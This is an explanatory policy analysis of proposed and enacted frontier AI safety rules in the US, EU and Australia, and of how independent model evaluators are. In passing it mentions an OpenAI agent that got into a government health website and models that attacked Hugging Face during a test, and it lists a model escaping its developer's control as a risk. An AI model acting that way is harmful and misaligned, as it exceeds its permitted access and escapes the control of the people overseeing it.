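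In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would operate without government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working on the idea, but as of 4 December no reliable source had reported that the authority had launched.

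As Li describes the plan, the authority would write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what companies' earlier voluntary promises require, support outside testing before release and certify auditors. It would also decide which models need evaluation. The organisers had not decided whether it should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some of the organisers think the center has too few resources to keep up.

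The comparison with FINRA is imperfect because FINRA has legal backing that the AI authority may lack. US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the industry. Stan notes that nobody has set out the AI authority's enforcement powers. If the law didn't require membership, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. The authority might still have some influence if large customers or insurers insisted on certified models.

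### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It doesn't prescribe tests or thresholds, but developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes a developer's voluntary commitments enforceable for as long as they remain in its framework.

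*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement such laws, argues for this approach. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The companies have much of the expertise, so these laws let them design their own precautions but require them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

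The Carnegie report doesn't claim that SB 53 is sufficient. It recommends that California strengthen its network of evaluators, make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also leaves open how detailed company frameworks should be.

Whether California's law works may depend on how specific companies' commitments are. It is possible to show that a company has broken a promise to withhold any model that breaks into a test network in more than 10% of attempts, but very hard to show that it has broken a promise to "take appropriate steps". Penalising companies for breaking their own rules therefore gives them a reason to write vague ones, and most of the frameworks that researchers graded in 2025 were already vague. California would have to require specific commitments before anyone could verify compliance.

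New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### Duties backed by a regulator

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Developers still choose most of their tests and thresholds, but the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and have its own staff or independent experts test a model. The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine these developers.

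NPR reports that the Act only recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to have their compliance independently audited every year, according to a summary of Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Such an audit could show that a company ran every test it had promised without showing that the tests were any good.

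| Arrangement | Who chooses tests and thresholds | Who sees the results | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | The company, its auditor and its board committee | No stated penalty |
| Planned standards authority | The authority sets common standards | Not settled | Not settled |
| California | Each developer | The public sees summaries, the state gets incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
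| New York | Each developer | The public sees frameworks, the state gets incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | Each developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The AI Office | Withdrawal of the model, or a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ greatly. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so a single Californian fine would hardly affect it. The largest possible EU fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. In California, the publicity of a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine.

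Australia plans to adopt binding duties too. On 10 November its government announced that developers of the most advanced models would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly, with "significant penalties" for failing to do so. The same day, it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the plan has no draft law or start date yet and doesn't say which models it would cover.

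### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

A federal law could replace the voluntary American arrangements with binding ones. The best-developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with support from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require developers to have risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger companies.

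The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that such an order could cover development and internal use as well as release. A power limited to releases would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test.

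Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites Politico, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

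Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since the government forced it to switch off two models in June without disclosing the security concern behind the order. A court could ask to see the evidence, but a hearing could take too long when danger is imminent. Legislators could combine the two proposals by letting the secretary suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for a longer suspension.

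In June, OpenAI published its own plan, proposing what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing facilities that no company can match. A senior OpenAI executive later endorsed compulsory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

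None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. On 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

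The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans. Trump could still veto the bill.

### How independent the evaluators are

Most of these arrangements depend on outsiders who can find problems a developer has missed or hidden. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

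As a rough calculation, suppose ten developers each release six models a year, and each model needs outside tests in three areas that take 20 business days apiece. That makes 3,600 days of work, enough to occupy about 16 teams all year. A few dozen testing organisations could manage this if the work arrived evenly and they all had the right specialists. But biology testers can't fill in for cyber testers, and competing developers often release models within days of each other.

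Developers also decide how much time and access an evaluator gets. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra, which is unusually short, but Dave Kasten, of the evaluator Palisade Research, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Developers can object that every extra week of evaluation costs them money and helps their competitors. A legal minimum would weaken that objection, since every competitor would have to wait too.

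To address the access problem, Anthropic announced in mid-September that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would have access similar to its own employees'. Evaluators who work in the company every day may notice things that a visitor with ten days would miss. But another part of Accenture already works with Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools, and those tools could become harder to sell if the evaluators reported a serious danger. When NPR asked about this, Accenture referred it to the two companies' press releases, which didn't mention the possible conflict, and Anthropic did not respond. Outsiders therefore can't tell how Accenture keeps the two jobs apart.

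METR, the non-profit that compared companies' frameworks, has disclosed its own conflicts of interest. It receives access to unreleased models and free use of AI products, and admits that this gives it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of the people who worked on the evaluation the disclosure covers have close personal relationships with company employees. METR also says that it accepts no other compensation from AI companies or their staff and controls its own research methods. Under a recently adopted policy, it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

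Some overlap is probably unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, whose consultancy assesses the safety of complex systems, said that people with enough expertise will usually have crossed paths during their careers. The same is true of policy advisers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on a list of possible scientific advisers to the planned standards authority, although Li notes that the organisers had not approached everyone on it. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither move shows that anyone softened the report's conclusions, but in a small field, people who expect to work for the companies later may be slow to criticise them.

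Payment creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. That would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still hire someone else the following year. Suppose a contract is worth $5 million a year, and a critical report raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 50%. The evaluator would expect to lose $2 million by publishing it (0.4 × $5 million). A regulator could remove most of this pressure by assigning evaluators to developers and paying them from a levy on the whole industry.

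Evaluators also need to be free to publish. Several post their full reports on their own websites, but no common rule determines what a report must include or what a developer can have removed. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, described transparency as "quite poor overall right now". Some evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that covers working conditions and conflicts of interest. The public learned through AEF-1 how little time SecureBio had. A contract could go further by guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish after the developer has had a fixed period to point out dangerous details.

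### Expertise and capture

The best argument for self-regulation is that developers know their models better than any official does and can change a test as soon as it stops being useful. But the same companies could write rules that hurt their competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

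A rule can favour large companies without anyone intending it. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.04% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. The FRONTIER Act gives smaller developers lighter duties to avoid this. That protects competition, but a small company can still build a dangerous model.

Capture could also make the rules too lenient. Li reports that the planned authority would probably leave Meta and many developers of open-weight models out of its first round of evaluations. This might spare them an unfair burden, but it would also exempt models that nobody can withdraw after release. Some people in the industry instead fear that the authority's standards will become a barrier to open-weight developers who had no part in writing them.

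A government regulator that consults only the largest companies may end up with the rules those companies would have written anyway. In August the White House discussed the regulation of advanced models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Publishing drafts and giving small developers, academics and potential victims a vote would help, whether or not the government is in charge.

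Some of the companies behind the planned authority now say that voluntary action isn't enough. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls for tighter rules on 30 November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that only the law could make every company comply, according to Elbalad News. He wanted compulsory tests and audits, full access for independent evaluators and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. This position is partly self-interested, because a company that already takes costly precautions gains when its competitors have to take them too. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that self-regulation is enough.

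### Whether the law can keep up

Legislators can keep a law from becoming outdated as quickly as its tests by putting the tests in a separate document that experts can revise. The EU does this with its Code, and Australia wants companies to respond to updated standards as the technology changes. But whoever revises the document then has much of the power, so the risk of capture shifts to them.

Some duties, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours or letting an independent tester examine a model, would make as much sense for a model from 2028 as for one from 2026. Thresholds go out of date faster. By the time Illinois begins its audits, companies may be building models far more capable than the ones its legislators had in mind.

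Voluntary rules can also change too quickly, as Anthropic's frequent revisions of its policy show. Elbalad News reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want common safety standards flexible enough to allow companies different approaches. That flexibility would help the standards stay useful after new discoveries, but if each company can meet them with its own tests, outsiders will again be unable to compare the results.

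### National rules and a global market

A government can set conditions for selling a model in its own country. Australia intends to apply its rules to every developer of advanced models that wants to operate there. This works as long as complying costs a developer less than leaving. A company that earned 1% of its revenue in Australia might well accept an extra audit but leave the market rather than delay its models worldwide. The EU can ask for more because companies would lose more revenue by leaving.

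Controlling market access doesn't protect a country from models that criminals use elsewhere. The attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions could connect it to any suitable model, including models the South Korean government had never examined. Downloadable weights make the problem worse because their developer may have no office or customers in the country, and so little to fear from its regulator.

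The United States has a smaller version of the same problem between its states. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Duplicate tests and incompatible forms are a better reason for a single rule than differences in strictness, because they add work without improving safety. Differences in strictness are easier to handle, since a company that reports every incident within 24 hours meets both California's and New York's deadlines.

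Trahan's version of the bill would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so states could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, including some of California's. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law.

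In September, 21 countries and the EU called for oversight of advanced AI. Two months later, a smaller group signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit, the signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. Cohere's signature suggests that it will accept common rules if it can help write them.

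The companies that signed the declaration agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when something goes wrong. They also promised to disclose what their models can do and to develop common technical standards. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, though they still can. According to BetaKit, nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to allow outside testing, but the declaration doesn't bind the US government, which asked both companies in September to withhold new models from British testers.
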